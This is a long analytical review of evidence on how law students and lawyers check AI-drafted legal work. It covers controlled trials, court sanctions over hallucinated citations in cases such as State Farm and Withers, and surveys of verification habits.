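Reviewers must understand the law to judge a draft, so it matters whether working with AI weakens that understanding. Nicholas Bednar, David Cleveland, Allan Erbsen and Daniel Schwarcz of the University of Minnesota expected that it would, and tested this with about 100 second- and third-year law students for *Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning* (2026).

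Each student played an associate at a law firm whose partner wanted to know about an unfamiliar rule on restrictions attached to personal property. The partner supplied five sources, 12 pages in all. The students then did four tasks, which Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* describes in detail:

| Task | Time limit | Who used AI |
|---|---|---|
| Write a memo setting out the rule | 75 minutes | Half the students |
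| Answer six multiple-choice questions without the sources | 10 minutes | Nobody |
| Write a memo applying the rule to new facts, with the first memo at hand | 60 minutes | Nobody |
| Revise the second memo | 20 minutes | Everybody |

The AI was Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model when the trial took place in autumn 2025. In an American Arbitration Association interview, *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, Schwarcz explains that the researchers told students using it for the first memo to upload the sources and have the model work out the rule. The students were then supposed to read the sources themselves, check the output and ask follow-up questions. The trial therefore shows what can happen when people are told to check the output, but provides little evidence about people who paste in an answer unread.

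AI improved the first memo by 60%, or 1.20 standard deviations, according to GIPA's *The research synthesis* (2026), an unsigned review of research on AI in education. The students who used AI also finished sooner, in about 61 minutes on average compared with 69 for those who didn't, according to *Does AI degrade human comprehension and reasoning?* (2026), an exchange between Schwarcz and a critic on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports.

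When the researchers took the AI away, the two groups did about equally well on the multiple-choice questions, averaging 3.86 and 3.88 out of six. The students who had used AI earlier then wrote second memos that were 24% better. Bednar and colleagues had predicted the opposite in writing before the trial.

Schwarcz attributes the second result to students who used AI at the start understanding the rule better and carrying that understanding forward. As evidence, he notes that the advantage disappears once the analysis controls for the quality of the first memo. But the students had that memo in front of them while they wrote the second, so they may just have had better notes. Their scores on the multiple-choice test, which they took without notes, showed no difference in understanding, although six questions are too few to detect a small one. The difference between understanding and good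 notes matters to a law firm because an associate with good notes can write a good memo but may not notice when the next AI draft misstates the law.

The final task is closer to reviewing an AI draft, since each student had to decide whether to accept an AI's changes to a memo. The students were well placed to judge because they had written the memos themselves and had spent more than two hours on the subject, but many of the better memos still got worse. According to GIPA, students who had scored below the average improved and those above it declined, with the lowest scorer gaining 1.91 points and the highest losing 8.08.

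Schwarcz suggests that the students were tired and short of time, and deferred too much to the AI. He says that AI revision can subtly make wording less precise, and that writers easily overlook this because they already know what they meant. Ehrlich's "factual drift" is the same kind of change in a litigator's draft. Schwarcz makes clear that he is speculating, and the trial did not vary fatigue or time. Shaw and Nave did vary time, and found that time pressure made little difference to how often people followed wrong answers. The trial's researchers sensibly advise against using AI when tired or rushed, but their trial is weak evidence for that advice.

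Regression to the mean is a simpler explanation that could account for part of the decline. Any score includes some luck, such as a generous grader, and the highest scores usually include more good luck than average. If graders marked the same memos again, unchanged, the top scores would tend to fall and the bottom ones to rise. This would produce the observed pattern of gains below roughly the average score and losses above it. Luck may not explain a loss as large as eight points, but the trial had no group that revised without AI, so nobody can say how much of the decline came from the tool.

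Earlier trials found different effects of AI on strong students. In *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis*, Choi and Schwarcz (2023) found that the effect of GPT-4 on law exams depended heavily on a student's starting skill. In the interview, Schwarcz says that GPT-4 helped weaker students and hurt others, but that better tools in a later trial helped everyone, including the strongest. The decline in the Minnesota trial may therefore be specific to hurried revision of work that was already good.

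### Errors that trained students handed in

Armin Alimardani, a law lecturer at the University of Wollongong in Australia, studied an untimed assignment in his elective on law and technology. Students wrote a policy submission on self-driving vehicles. He encouraged them to use AI, taught them to verify its output and gave them feedback on practice exercises. Of the 72 students, 28 agreed to let him study their work.

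Several students still submitted false information. In *The siren's song of GenAI*, an LSJ article for Australian lawyers, Alimardani writes that students rarely cited entirely invented sources and more often cited a genuine source for something it did not say. One wrote that self-driving vehicles "could remove up to 9 out of 10 cars in urban areas". The source made that claim only for shared vehicles combined with high-capacity public transport, in a mid-sized European city. Another student correctly reported that autonomous haul trucks had moved five billion tons of material, but added a date that was not in the source.

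These are misgrounded citations, and they are hard to catch because much of each sentence is right. A student who searched the haul-truck source for "5 billion" would have found it and might have stopped checking.

Alimardani suggests that a process he calls "verification drift" explains some of these failures. Users start out cautious because they know AI makes things up. As they read, the confident tone and the mixture of true and false details persuade them that the text is reliable, and checking starts to seem unnecessary. The University of Wollongong's *Why the use of GenAI in higher education is a cautionary tale* presents drift as part of the reason guidelines and training are not enough.

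Alimardani calls drift "one possible explanation" and did not measure it, though the idea is plausible and many lawyers will recognise it. He had the finished assignments and the students' reflective notes on how they had used AI, but no record of which sources they opened or when. The errors could have come from students who checked less carefully as they went on, but also from students who never intended to check, ran out of time, or confirmed only that each source existed.

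In verification drift, a reviewer comes to think the text is more reliable, whereas vigilance decrement and verification fatigue can affect a reviewer who still distrusts it. An experimenter could separate them by asking reviewers at intervals how reliable they think a draft is and logging which sources they open. If reviewers are drifting, their trust should rise before they start checking less. Fatigued reviewers should check less even if their trust stays the same.

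The study also cannot show how much AI contributed, because students misdescribed sources long before language models existed and Alimardani had no comparison group writing without AI. The students who volunteered their work may also have been more careful than their classmates, or more enthusiastic about AI.

Alimardani admits in LSJ that he initially overlooked several plausible inaccuracies when marking. He found them only when he spent several hours on each assignment, comparing every claim with its source, and he doubts that he would have noticed many of the problems without the study. He was an expert in the subject and knew that students had used AI, yet ordinary careful reading was not enough. This is one person's recollection, but it agrees with Ehrlich's distinction between proofreading and verification. The hours Alimardani spent checking each assignment may exceed the time the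 AI saved, and he concludes that traditional research will sometimes be quicker.

A larger trial, by Schwarcz and a different group of colleagues, counted invented material in submitted work, this time with a comparison group. According to Law Quadrangle (2025), the University of Michigan's law school magazine, 127 students from Michigan and Minnesota each completed six assignments, such as drafting a contract or analysing a complaint. They did two without AI, two with the reasoning model o1-preview and two with Vincent, a legal product that retrieves sources before answering. Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance* reports 11 invented facts in the work done with o1-preview, three with Vincent and four without AI.

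With two assignments per student, each count comes from roughly 250 pieces of work. The difference between 11 and four could be chance, and students working alone clearly made things up too. The totals count only what remained after students had finished with the output, so they do not give a detection rate. Careless students using an accurate tool could produce the same total as careful students using an unreliable one. Measuring detection would require saving the AI's original answers and comparing them with what the students submitted.

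### Distrust that does not find errors

Some lawyers already distrust AI in general. In *It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI* (2024), Harašta, Novotná and Savelka asked 75 lawyers and law students to rate legal documents for correctness and language quality. Participants clearly preferred documents they believed a person had written.

That bias is the opposite of automation bias, but it would not necessarily help anyone catch a false citation. Marking a document down because of its supposed author is like lowering the threshold for suspicion without raising *d′*. The distrust also depends on knowing where the text came from. A partner reviewing an associate's brief may not know that a model wrote half of it, and a lawyer who has spent hours editing an AI draft may come to think of it as their own.

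Users are also bad at judging how much AI has helped them. In the trial with o1-preview and Vincent, the students rated AI about equally helpful on all six assignments, according to GIPA, although the measured benefit ranged from substantial to none (on a confidentiality agreement). They underrated o1-preview on the assignments where it helped most. People who can't tell which tasks a tool does well will have trouble deciding which parts of a draft to check, even if their overall trust in the tool is about right.

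### From students to lawyers, and from a checklist to a brief

Law students are reasonable stand-ins for junior associates, and many of them will soon be doing this kind of review, but they are worse stand-ins for experienced lawyers. Schwarcz says in the American Arbitration Association interview that he has not tested whether his results apply to experienced attorneys because paying about 100 of them for three hours each would cost too much. He predicts that senior lawyers would get more from AI because much of their work is evaluating other people's drafts. In the earlier experiments, experience often helped radiologists resist wrong suggestions, but more experienced pilots made more omission errors.

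The experiments with practising lawyers are small or don't measure how well lawyers find errors. Worledge and colleagues cite one in which four software intellectual-property lawyers used a specialised model to check whether uses of datasets complied with their licences. The lawyers saved a lot of time, but the researchers did not measure any change in accuracy. Harašta and colleagues measured preferences. None of the studies described here gave lawyers or judges a finished brief with planted errors and counted how many they found, which would be the most direct test of a cite-check.

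The debt-collection experiment comes closest, but its results should be applied to briefs with some caution. The students had a list of seven requirements, which made missing content much easier to find. If a case file lacked a sworn declaration, for example, they would discover this when they checked for one. Reviewers have no such list for a brief, so nothing prompts them to look for a controlling case that the draft omits.

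The evidence was also in the file, often on a page that the assistant had already found. A reviewer checking a brief's citation to *Blackwell v. Eskin* would have to fetch the opinion from a database, read it and decide whether it supports a point about defamation. The chain of ownership was the requirement most like that task, and it took more reasoning than the others. Students with the assistant caught three of six defects in it, the same as students without the assistant, and did not save a statistically significant amount of time. Six defects are too few to prove much, but the result gives no reason to think that the gains on dates and addresses would extend to judging what a case decided.

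The two jobs also differ in what the AI writes. The assistant produced a one-line recommendation about somebody else's paperwork, and the reviewer had to answer each question separately. When a lawyer reviews an AI-drafted brief, the AI's text is itself the document under review. It supports the conclusion the client wants, and every sentence stays unless the lawyer changes it. Over-reliance would probably be higher in those conditions, but no one can estimate from these studies how much higher.

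Worledge's results, like Skitka's, suggest that people can benefit from an aid and over-rely on it at the same time. A law firm that tracks only the average quality of its work after adopting AI will not notice if its lawyers start missing errors they would once have caught.

Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study in the Los Angeles court with staff who do this review professionally. It could provide prolonged use and enough defects to measure how many reviewers catch, both of which their experiment lacked. The court sends its staff as many as 30,000 debt-collection requests a year. If 4% have a defect that should prevent judgment, as in the audit, the staff would see up to about 1,200 serious defects, compared with 11 in the student experiment. To measure how many the staff catch, the researchers will have to audit a large sample independently, and their assistants took an average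 of 14 minutes per case.

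## Court records of reviews that missed AI errors

Lawyers who file false citations often have to explain themselves to a judge, and some describe in detail who read the draft and what each person checked. These accounts come from practising lawyers working on real cases, where money and reputations were at stake, unlike in the experiments. The accounts cover only failures, and the lawyers had strong reasons to present themselves well, but the accounts often make clear whether anyone opened the sources.

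### A brief that two firms left unchecked

In April 2025 two law firms, Ellis George and K&L Gates, filed a ten-page brief for a client suing the insurer State Farm. Michael Wilner, the retired judge supervising a dispute over documents in the case, found that about nine of the brief's 27 citations were wrong. At least two of the cited cases did not exist, and several quotations were false. His sanctions order, with the lawyers' sworn declarations attached, is in the records of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2025).

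Trent Copeland, a partner at Ellis George, was preparing for a trial set to start on 14 April, the day the brief was due. He used CoCounsel, Westlaw's AI tool and Google Gemini to put together an outline with citations. On 9 April he emailed it to two K&L Gates lawyers without telling them that he had used AI.

An associate at K&L Gates then drafted the brief. He verified the cases he had found himself on Westlaw, but not the ones in the outline. He had once worked at Ellis George and believed its lawyers had already checked them. A K&L Gates partner commented on the argument and presumed the final steps would include a cite-check. Copeland also assumed someone had done one.

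The associate knew how to do a cite-check, because he did one for his own research. He thought he was relying on a respected colleague, so his mistake was not automation bias. Copeland's mistake fits automation bias better. He knew the California bar's guidance on AI errors but still believed his notes accurately reflected the law. He was also short of time, and he could not tell whether the errors came from a tool or from his own copying.

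Copeland blamed haste, and his firm had trouble submitting the brief before the noon deadline. But the lawyers had received the outline five days earlier. When Wilner later ordered a full check, three of them finished it within three days.

Wilner discovered the problem because he looked up cases that had impressed him. He could not find *Booth v. Allstate*, or the passage that the brief quoted from *National Steel Products v. Superior Court*. He emailed the lawyers at about 4 pm, and about two hours later they filed a version that removed those two errors but still contained about half a dozen others. The K&L Gates partner explained that he had been confident the problem was mostly limited to what Wilner had found. But two false citations among 27 should have made him suspect the rest.

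Even the sworn re-check contained mistakes. Wilner had found the genuine *National Steel* passage on page 483, but all three lawyers cited page 477. Copeland and the K&L Gates partner each offered the same two real cases to replace *Booth*, with the same two citation errors: "137 A.2d" for 137 A.D.2d and "9 Ohio St. 3d" for 91 Ohio St. 3d. Copeland said he had compared his findings with his colleagues', so these were not independent checks.

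Wilner called the affair a "collective debacle". He struck the briefs, refused the client's request for documents and ordered the firms to pay $31,100.

### Training and a second review at Sullivan & Cromwell

Sullivan & Cromwell, a large New York firm, had more safeguards. Before its lawyers could use AI tools, they had to complete two training modules, where they were taught to "trust nothing and verify everything". The firm also had a general process for reviewing citations, but on 9 April 2026 it filed an emergency bankruptcy motion containing AI hallucinations.

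In a letter in *In re Prince Global Holdings Limited, et al* (2026), Sullivan & Cromwell partner Andrew Dietderich told the court that the firm's lawyers had not followed its AI policy and that the citation review had then missed the errors. He learned of them a week after the filing, and thanked another law firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, for pointing them out.

A schedule attached to the letter corrects 21 paragraphs of the motion, but not every correction fixes a hallucination. Some only change a capital letter or the numbering of a list. Others change the volume, page and year of a case, or replace the words quoted from a decision, as with *Hausler v. JPMorgan Chase Bank*. Dietderich wrote that some errors seemed to come wholly or partly from manual mistakes, but he did not identify which ones.

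The schedule also corrects 21 paragraphs in five other documents from the same case. The firm does not believe AI caused these errors. Many are wrong page or paragraph references, and one confuses a section of the bankruptcy code with a procedural rule. If those documents went through the same citation review, the reviewers missed ordinary human mistakes too, which would suggest that the review was generally weak more than that the reviewers especially trusted AI. Still, the motion had as many faulty paragraphs as the other five documents combined, so AI may have given the reviewers more errors to catch.

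Dietderich did not say who reviewed the citations, whether they opened the decisions or how long they had. The reviewers may have skipped some citations, looked only for case names or read the opinions too quickly. The letter is good evidence that training and a second review can both fail on the same document, but it does not show why they failed or how many errors the same safeguards had caught in other filings.

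### A verification policy that a partner ignored

In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a dispute over legal fees in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi, Judge Sharion Aycock found six invented cases across both sides' filings. All four lawyers admitted that they had not verified the citations. Aycock examined each lawyer's conduct in her *Sanctions Order*, issued on 8 June 2026.

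The city's lead lawyer was a partner in a Texas firm whose 2025 AI policy required lawyers to independently verify the output of its research software. Most of the legal education courses she took that year also covered AI. She still filed citations to four invented cases without checking them. She first told the court that the software was not built to cover Mississippi, then said that it was. Aycock found that she had deliberately disregarded her firm's safeguard and had acted in bad faith.

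The opposing lead lawyer worked alone and had no AI policy. She drafted her brief with a program called First Drafts and said she had not known that AI could invent cases. Aycock did not believe her. In March 2026, two months after apologising at the hearing, the lawyer filed two documents with invented authority in a Louisiana bankruptcy court. By then she knew from experience that AI could invent cases, so ignorance cannot explain those filings, and excessive faith in the tool is a poor explanation too.

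Each side also had a local Mississippi lawyer who signed the filings. One had discussed drafts with her co-counsel but never looked up the citations. The other had allowed his co-counsel to add his signature to earlier filings that he had not read. Neither knew that AI was involved. Aycock found them negligent and careless but not in bad faith, fined each $1,000 and removed them from the case. She fined the lead lawyers $2,500 and $3,500 and barred both from her court for two years.

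After the court raised the problem, the local lawyer for Withers arranged a check of every citation in his filings in that court. The check found a fake quotation and other misstatements of law that the judge had not listed. An ordinary cite-check before filing could therefore have caught these errors.

The city's lead lawyer stressed that her legal points were correct even though the cases were fake. The State Farm lawyers had said something similar about several of their citations. Aycock gave no credit for this, agreeing with another court that such a result was a "stroke of pure luck". But the correctness of the legal points helps explain how the errors got through. A lawyer who knows the rule has little reason to suspect a case cited for it, so reading the draft alone gives almost no chance of catching the fake.

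### A correction that removed only the quotation marks

Richard Rollo, a Delaware lawyer who chaired the AI subcommittee at Richards, Layton & Finger, was running a trial of Perplexity Enterprise, an AI search tool the firm had not approved for general use. According to Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (2026), Rollo used it to help draft and condense arguments for a brief in *Leiske v. Kidd*. He gave the cite-check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, then filed the brief in January 2026 without verifying the authorities himself.

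Five days later, the opposing lawyers pointed out false quotations and invented statements of law in the brief. Rollo filed a corrected version the next day. It removed the quotation marks around the false statements but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases, the judge recounts in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (Will, 2026).

For example, the corrected brief still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.* for the principle that fiduciaries almost always have personal financial stakes aligned with the entities they serve. *Perconti* is a real case, but it is about using corporate funds for personal benefit and does not contain that principle. When the opposing lawyers objected again, Rollo replied that the authorities "are real" and "support the arguments advanced".

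In a July 2026 letter, Vice Chancellor Lori Will ordered Rollo to explain why he had kept the false propositions and whether he had read the opinions before filing the correction. He might have confirmed only that the cases existed, opened them and found what he expected, or kept the sentences because replacing them would have meant rewriting the argument. The faulty correction is strong evidence of a failed review, but it is consistent with all three explanations.

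Will ordered Rollo to pay $2,500 on 13 November 2026, the date Brinsa gives for the final decision. Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500* reports that she found a lack of care. She did not sanction the firm, which had a policy requiring an experienced lawyer to review AI output and had trained more than 200 employees. According to Brinsa, she also declined to order more training for Rollo because he had taken several AI courses and led the firm's own.

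### Different failures behind the same kind of filing

The four cases involved at least six reviews, counting the corrections separately. Most of the documented failures were failures to check at all.

| Review | What the lawyers did | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|
| State Farm, first brief | The associate checked his own cases but not the outline's | No check of the AI citations |
| State Farm, corrected brief | The lawyers replaced the two citations Wilner had questioned | No check of the rest |
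| Sullivan & Cromwell motion | The citation review missed the errors | Unknown |
| *Withers*, both sides | Four lawyers filed or signed without verifying | No check |
| *Leiske*, first brief | A junior lawyer and a paralegal did the cite-check, and Rollo did not verify it | Errors missed in the check, for unknown reasons |
| *Leiske*, corrected brief | Rollo removed quotation marks and kept the false descriptions | Perhaps only existence checked, or the opinions misread |

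Checking only that a cited case exists is becoming less useful. In February 2026 the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit observed that AI errors now often take the form of false quotations or statements of law (Calvert 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). In an extreme example, the 2025 California appeal *Noland v. Land of the Free*, nearly all the legal quotations in the opening brief were false, but only a few of the cited cases did not exist (Daily Journal, *When AI gets lawyers in trouble, sanctions and state bar discipline loom*). A reviewer who only looked up the case names would have found those few and missed most of the false quotations.

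A misread source is harder to identify from a court file, because the brief reads the same whether the lawyer misunderstood the opinion or never opened it. The wrong page number in the State Farm re-check is the closest to a clear example, since the lawyers swore that they had reviewed the citation. A lawyer who used a second AI program to check the first and accepted its wrong answer would be making another commission error, but nobody in these four cases is known to have run such a check.

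The K&L Gates lawyers and the local counsel in *Withers* thought they were relying on people, so their failures were not automation bias. Copeland, Rollo and the two lead lawyers in *Withers* relied on AI output, but that alone does not prove they overrated its accuracy. They may have expected errors and decided not to look for them.

Some lawyers blame the errors they missed on unfamiliarity with AI. In *Ledoux v. Outliers*, a lawyer whose filings contained dozens of errors said in 2026 that she was unfamiliar with the two consumer AI tools she had used. NWSidebar's *Federal Court* (2026) reports that the court was unimpressed, partly because she had done little to correct the errors after the opposing lawyer raised them. A lawyer who does not know that a tool invents cases could fairly be called over-reliant, but a short explanation should fix that, and ignorance becomes a less believable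 excuse each year.

Time pressure explains missed errors better than trust in AI does for some lawyers who sign a brief at the end of drafting. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware federal case in which local counsel said he had received the brief at the last minute. The judge found local counsel had broken professional rules but fined only the other two lawyers. A lawyer who distrusts every citation can still lack the time to check them.

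Other cases involve dishonesty. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) quotes a decision about a lawyer who admitted misleading the court about the use of AI in a motion. Even after learning that the motion contained fabricated quotations, she filed two more documents with errors. Brinsa describes a federal case in which a government lawyer blamed false quotations on a draft filed by mistake and did not disclose that they came from an AI platform. The Justice Department's internal investigators found that he had knowingly violated his duty of candour. Lying after an error comes to light is misconduct, but it doesn't do much to explain why the lawyer missed the error.

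### Is plain negligence enough?

Negligence is the simplest explanation for all these cases, and on this view "automation bias" is a euphemism for it. Looking up a case usually takes minutes and lawyers know they have to do it, but many of these lawyers did not. Long before language models existed, some lawyers cited cases they had not read. Courts can also decide these cases without considering psychology. Under Rule 11, the federal rule on what a lawyer certifies by signing a filing, a judge asks whether the lawyer made a reasonable inquiry, and honest belief is no defence.

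The cases support much of this argument. In *Withers*, none of the four lawyers verified the citations, and one habitually lent his signature to documents he had not read. In the patent case *Lexos Media*, the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas (2026) similarly found that five lawyers had violated Rule 11 by signing filings with fabricated or misrepresented authority. Sullivan & Cromwell's corrections also included many errors that the firm attributes to people. When lawyers in the State Farm case and *Withers* finally compared citations with their sources, they found problems that nobody had pointed out to them, so lack of skill was not the main obstacle.

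General carelessness does not explain every failure, though. The K&L Gates associate checked the cases he had found but not those he believed a reliable firm had checked. Like someone with automation bias, he trusted a source too much, but his source was a colleague. A warning about AI would not have helped him, because he did not know he was dealing with AI output.

Simple inattention also does not easily explain Rollo's correction. He already knew that AI had introduced errors into the brief, and the court and his opponents were likely to read the new version closely. He may still have trusted the AI's account of the law, which would be automation bias. But he also had an argument to defend and a brief to rewrite. He may have been reluctant to reject the false statements because of the extra work, like the workers who had to correct figures in the experiment by Beck and colleagues.

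Months of apparently trouble-free use could also have made some of these lawyers complacent. The solo lawyer in *Withers* said at the January hearing that she had used First Drafts for about six months, including in other cases. The city's lead lawyer had used her firm's software for 90 days before the court raised the problem. Since neither verified the output, they might have taken a lack of complaints as evidence that the tools were accurate, though neither is recorded as giving that reason.

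A lawyer's failure to check a draft can be both negligent and a result of automation bias. Negligence is a judgement that someone took too little care, while automation bias is one possible reason they did. To tell whether it was the reason, we would need to know whether the same lawyer would have opened the sources if a junior colleague had written the draft. The local lawyer who let others use his signature probably would not have. For Copeland and Rollo, there is no way to tell.

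Overall, these cases are better evidence for a basic failure to check, often made worse by trust in colleagues, than for a special tendency to trust machines. They are also a reason to apply any checking rule to every citation, whoever supplied it, because a rule limited to text known to come from AI would not have applied to the K&L Gates lawyers or to either local lawyer in *Withers*.

### What a count of court cases can show

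Four cases are too few to show how common these failures are. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, maintains the best-known database of court decisions about AI hallucinations. It covers people representing themselves as well as lawyers, so its total is not a count of failed professional reviews. Many self-represented people have no legal training or access to Westlaw, so their errors reveal little about how a law firm checks a draft.

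Even a count restricted to lawyers would be hard to interpret, because it depends on several unknown quantities:

recorded cases = AI-assisted filings × share with an error left after review × chance that someone notices and a court records it

The public tracker that Demir cites listed 2,203 matters. If, for illustration, these all came from one million AI-assisted filings and courts recorded every faulty one, about 0.22% of the filings would have contained errors. If courts recorded one faulty filing in twenty, the share would be 4.4%. The number of AI-assisted filings is also unknown, so the true share could lie well outside this range.

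The number of recorded cases may rise from one quarter to the next because lawyers are checking less carefully, because more lawyers are using AI, or because judges and opponents are looking harder for errors. Either of the last two could raise the count even while the average review improves.

One missing figure is the number of filings that involve AI. Brinsa describes a Stanford study of 127,518 civil complaints filed from 2020 to 2026 in four county courts in California and Oklahoma. However, complaints are a poor guide to briefs because they mainly set out facts and claims and often cite few cases. An estimate of AI use would also not measure how carefully anyone had checked the text.

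The errors that reach a database are not a random sample either. Someone outside the responsible firm noticed the problem in all four cases: Wilner looked up cases that interested him, Aycock could not find several authorities, and other law firms exposed the errors in the remaining two. Briefs in contested cases attract this kind of attention, but an internal memo or a contract may never have a reader who is trying to find fault with it.

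Court records also omit successful reviews, because no judge hears about a false citation that an associate removes before filing. The records therefore cannot provide a detection rate. A firm with a thousand successful checks and one public failure would look the same in a database as a firm that never checks and has been caught once.

The lawyers' explanations also need caution, because contrition can reduce the penalty. Wilner spared the individual lawyers in the State Farm case partly because he found their apologies sincere, and the Fifth Circuit said in *Fletcher v. Experian* that a more forthcoming lawyer would probably have received a lighter sanction. Richards Layton and Rollo apologised while asking the court not to impose sanctions, according to Law360's *Richards Layton Apologizes For AI Errors In Chancery Case*. Rollo had at first attributed the failure to an oversight in the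 paralegal's cite-check, and only later accepted full responsibility. In *Withers*, the city's lead lawyer denied violating Rule 11, then stopped disputing the violation at the hearing.

Lawyers who missed AI errors have good reason to describe the failure as an oversight or a misunderstanding. None of the lawyers in the four cases is reported to have said that they weighed the risk and decided checking was not worth the time. Some may have done so, but admitting it would have come close to confessing to bad faith.

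## Surveys, interviews and measurements of how much lawyers check

Nearly all the evidence on everyday checking in law comes from surveys and interviews. These include people who have never had to explain an error to a judge, but they rely on respondents knowing how carefully they check and being willing to admit it.

### Students who had met a fake citation

*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) surveyed 380 undergraduate law students in India with an anonymous online form. They reported how often they compared AI-generated citations with a verified source such as SCC Online, an Indian case-law database. On a scale up to 5, students who had met fabricated citations several times averaged 4.2, and those who had never met one averaged 2.8. Of the whole sample, 52.6% said they cross-checked only "Sometimes".

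John and colleagues suggest that students start checking in reaction to a fake citation, though they accept that a single survey cannot establish this. It is at least as plausible that checking leads students to find the fakes. A student who never looks up a case is unlikely to discover that it is invented, so students who check more will report more fakes even if the fakes never changed their habits. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by showing a fabricated citation to a random half of a class and recording which sources everyone opens afterwards.

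Most of the students (81.6%) knew that submitting invented cases to an Indian court can lead to contempt proceedings. Since 52.6% checked only sometimes, at least a third of the sample must have done so despite knowing about the penalty. This is some evidence against the argument in *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) that attorneys now check AI-generated briefs because the sanctions for not checking are too severe to risk. The paper's evidence is that courts have sanctioned lawyers and ordered them to certify their AI use, which doesn't show how many lawyers check. Students have less to lose than lawyers, but practising lawyers skip checks too. Warren (2025), in *GenAI hallucinations are still pervasive in legal filings*, describes a lawyer in *Kaur v. Desso* who admitted knowing that AI tools invent citations but had rushed the filing because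 of an imminent deportation.

### What law-firm leaders say about their juniors

In September and October 2025, the consultancy Positive Group and its academic partners interviewed 16 senior leaders at commercial law firms in six countries. The interviews led to a much-quoted warning that law firms risk "cognitive surrender" to AI. According to IDM's *Law Firms Risk 'Cognitive Surrender' to AI*, the resulting report finds that dependence on machines is impairing professional judgement, particularly among junior lawyers.

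Sixteen interviews with leaders can show what leaders worry about, but establishing that juniors' judgement has got worse would require testing the juniors. Positive Group also has a commercial interest in the diagnosis, because it is a behavioural consultancy and its chief executive argues that firms need "a psychological shift" more than a compliance policy.

The phrase "cognitive surrender" causes some confusion because Shaw and Nave used it for their puzzle experiments, which Lawyers Weekly applies to litigation. Those experiments measured behaviour, mostly on short puzzles unrelated to law, while the interviews were about lawyers but didn't measure behaviour. Citing the two together as proof of cognitive surrender in law firms overstates the evidence.

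Other surveys asked about new lawyers' checking skills. In January 2026, 69% of UK legal professionals were worried that new lawyers lacked source-checking skills, according to LexisNexis' *AI literacy is the new standard. Are you meeting it?*. ABA Journal's *New lawyers are expected to be AI savvy, new study shows* reports a Bloomberg Law survey in which 76% of attorneys expected graduates to be able to cite-check AI-generated material. The court records give little reason to single out juniors, since Copeland was a partner and Rollo chaired his firm's AI subcommittee.

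For *Reimagining Legal Fact Verification with GenAI*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 lawyers about their own work, for 45 to 60 minutes each. The lawyers handled matters such as corporate transactions and compliance. They used generative AI to draft and polish language, but limited its use in verifying facts because they worried about accuracy, confidentiality and liability. The sample was small, recruitment began with one researcher's social media contacts, and the study deliberately included people who had never used generative AI.

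Han and colleagues also explain why such lawyers find it hard to answer the question "Do you verify?" The lawyers compare a client's documents with official registers and third-party reports, and return to earlier conclusions when new documents arrive. A litigator, by contrast, can at least count the cited cases they opened.

### What practising lawyers report

Morae, a legal services company, surveyed 850 senior legal professionals in Australia, the Middle East, Britain and the US. Half worked in-house and half in private practice. The Global Legal Post's *Majority of legal professionals say AI verification costs outweigh AI benefits* reports that 41% said they checked all AI outputs and 48% said they checked sensitive ones.

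Neither answer specifies what the checking involved, which might be anything from reading a memo through before sending it to opening every authority. One option Williams lists for a lawyer who finds full verification too costly is to verify what can be verified, accept the risk on the rest and certify the document. A lawyer who does that could honestly report checking every output.

Most other surveys ask about something closely related to checking. Legal Cheek's *Lawyers are using AI despite lacking trust in it, research finds* (2026) covers one by the recruitment firm Paragon Legal. The legal AI company Supio surveyed personal-injury attorneys for its *Why won't attorneys use AI output they can't verify?* (2026). LexisNexis' *Scaling up* (2026) and Law360's *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* (2026) have larger samples.

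| Reported by | Sample and date | Closest result to checking |
|---|---|---|
| The Global Legal Post | 850 senior legal professionals, no date given | 41% check all AI outputs, 48% check sensitive ones |
| Legal Cheek | More than 250 legal professionals, published February 2026 | 67% have had to override or correct AI output |
| Supio | 207 US personal-injury attorneys, March 2026 | 99% will not use AI content they cannot verify |
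| LexisNexis | 543 UK legal professionals, mid-2026 | 83% are concerned about inaccurate or fabricated output |
| Law360 | 506 attorneys, November 2025 to January 2026 | Wrong answers are firm lawyers' greatest concern about AI |

The 99% figure is the easiest to misread, because attorneys who refuse to use content they cannot verify may still use content they could have verified but didn't. The 67% who have corrected AI output evidently found some errors, but the figure doesn't show how many they missed, since it would include a lawyer who caught only one error in ten.

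Being concerned about errors does not mean checking for them, either. LexisNexis found that the share of respondents concerned about inaccurate output had risen from 57% in early 2024 to 83%, while the share using AI had reached 94%.

 

None of the surveys reports how many minutes lawyers spend checking each source or covers whether they check less carefully at the end of a long brief. In Morae's survey, 67% of respondents thought the burden of human verification outweighed the expected benefits of AI. An in-house leader told LexisNexis that reviewing AI output can sometimes take as long as drafting the document oneself. Lawyers who feel this way could stop using the tool, keep using it despite the burden, or check less, but the published results do not show how many did each.

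### Lawyers who thought they had found 75%

An experiment from the 1980s shows that lawyers can greatly overestimate their own thoroughness. *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985) tested STAIRS, IBM software that searched the full text of documents. The database held almost 40,000 documents, about 350,000 pages, which a company had assembled to defend a lawsuit. *STAIRS Redux* (Blair, 1996) later identified the case as a $237 million dispute over the construction of BART, the San Francisco area's rail system. The parties had just settled, and the two lawyers in the experiment knew the case well because they had led the defence.

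The lawyers wrote 51 requests for information, and two paralegals turned them into searches. For each request, the lawyer graded the retrieved documents as vital, satisfactory, marginally relevant or irrelevant, and could ask for further searches as often as they liked. The lawyers had said they needed at least 75% of the relevant documents. Searching on a request ended only when the lawyer stated in writing that they were satisfied the results met that standard.

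Blair and Maron then looked for what the searches had missed. They chose parts of the remaining database that seemed likely to contain relevant documents and drew random samples from them. The lawyers graded these samples without knowing that they were not ordinary search results. Across the 40 requests measured, the searches had found an average of 20% of the relevant documents. That figure is a maximum because Blair and Maron did not sample the rest of the database.

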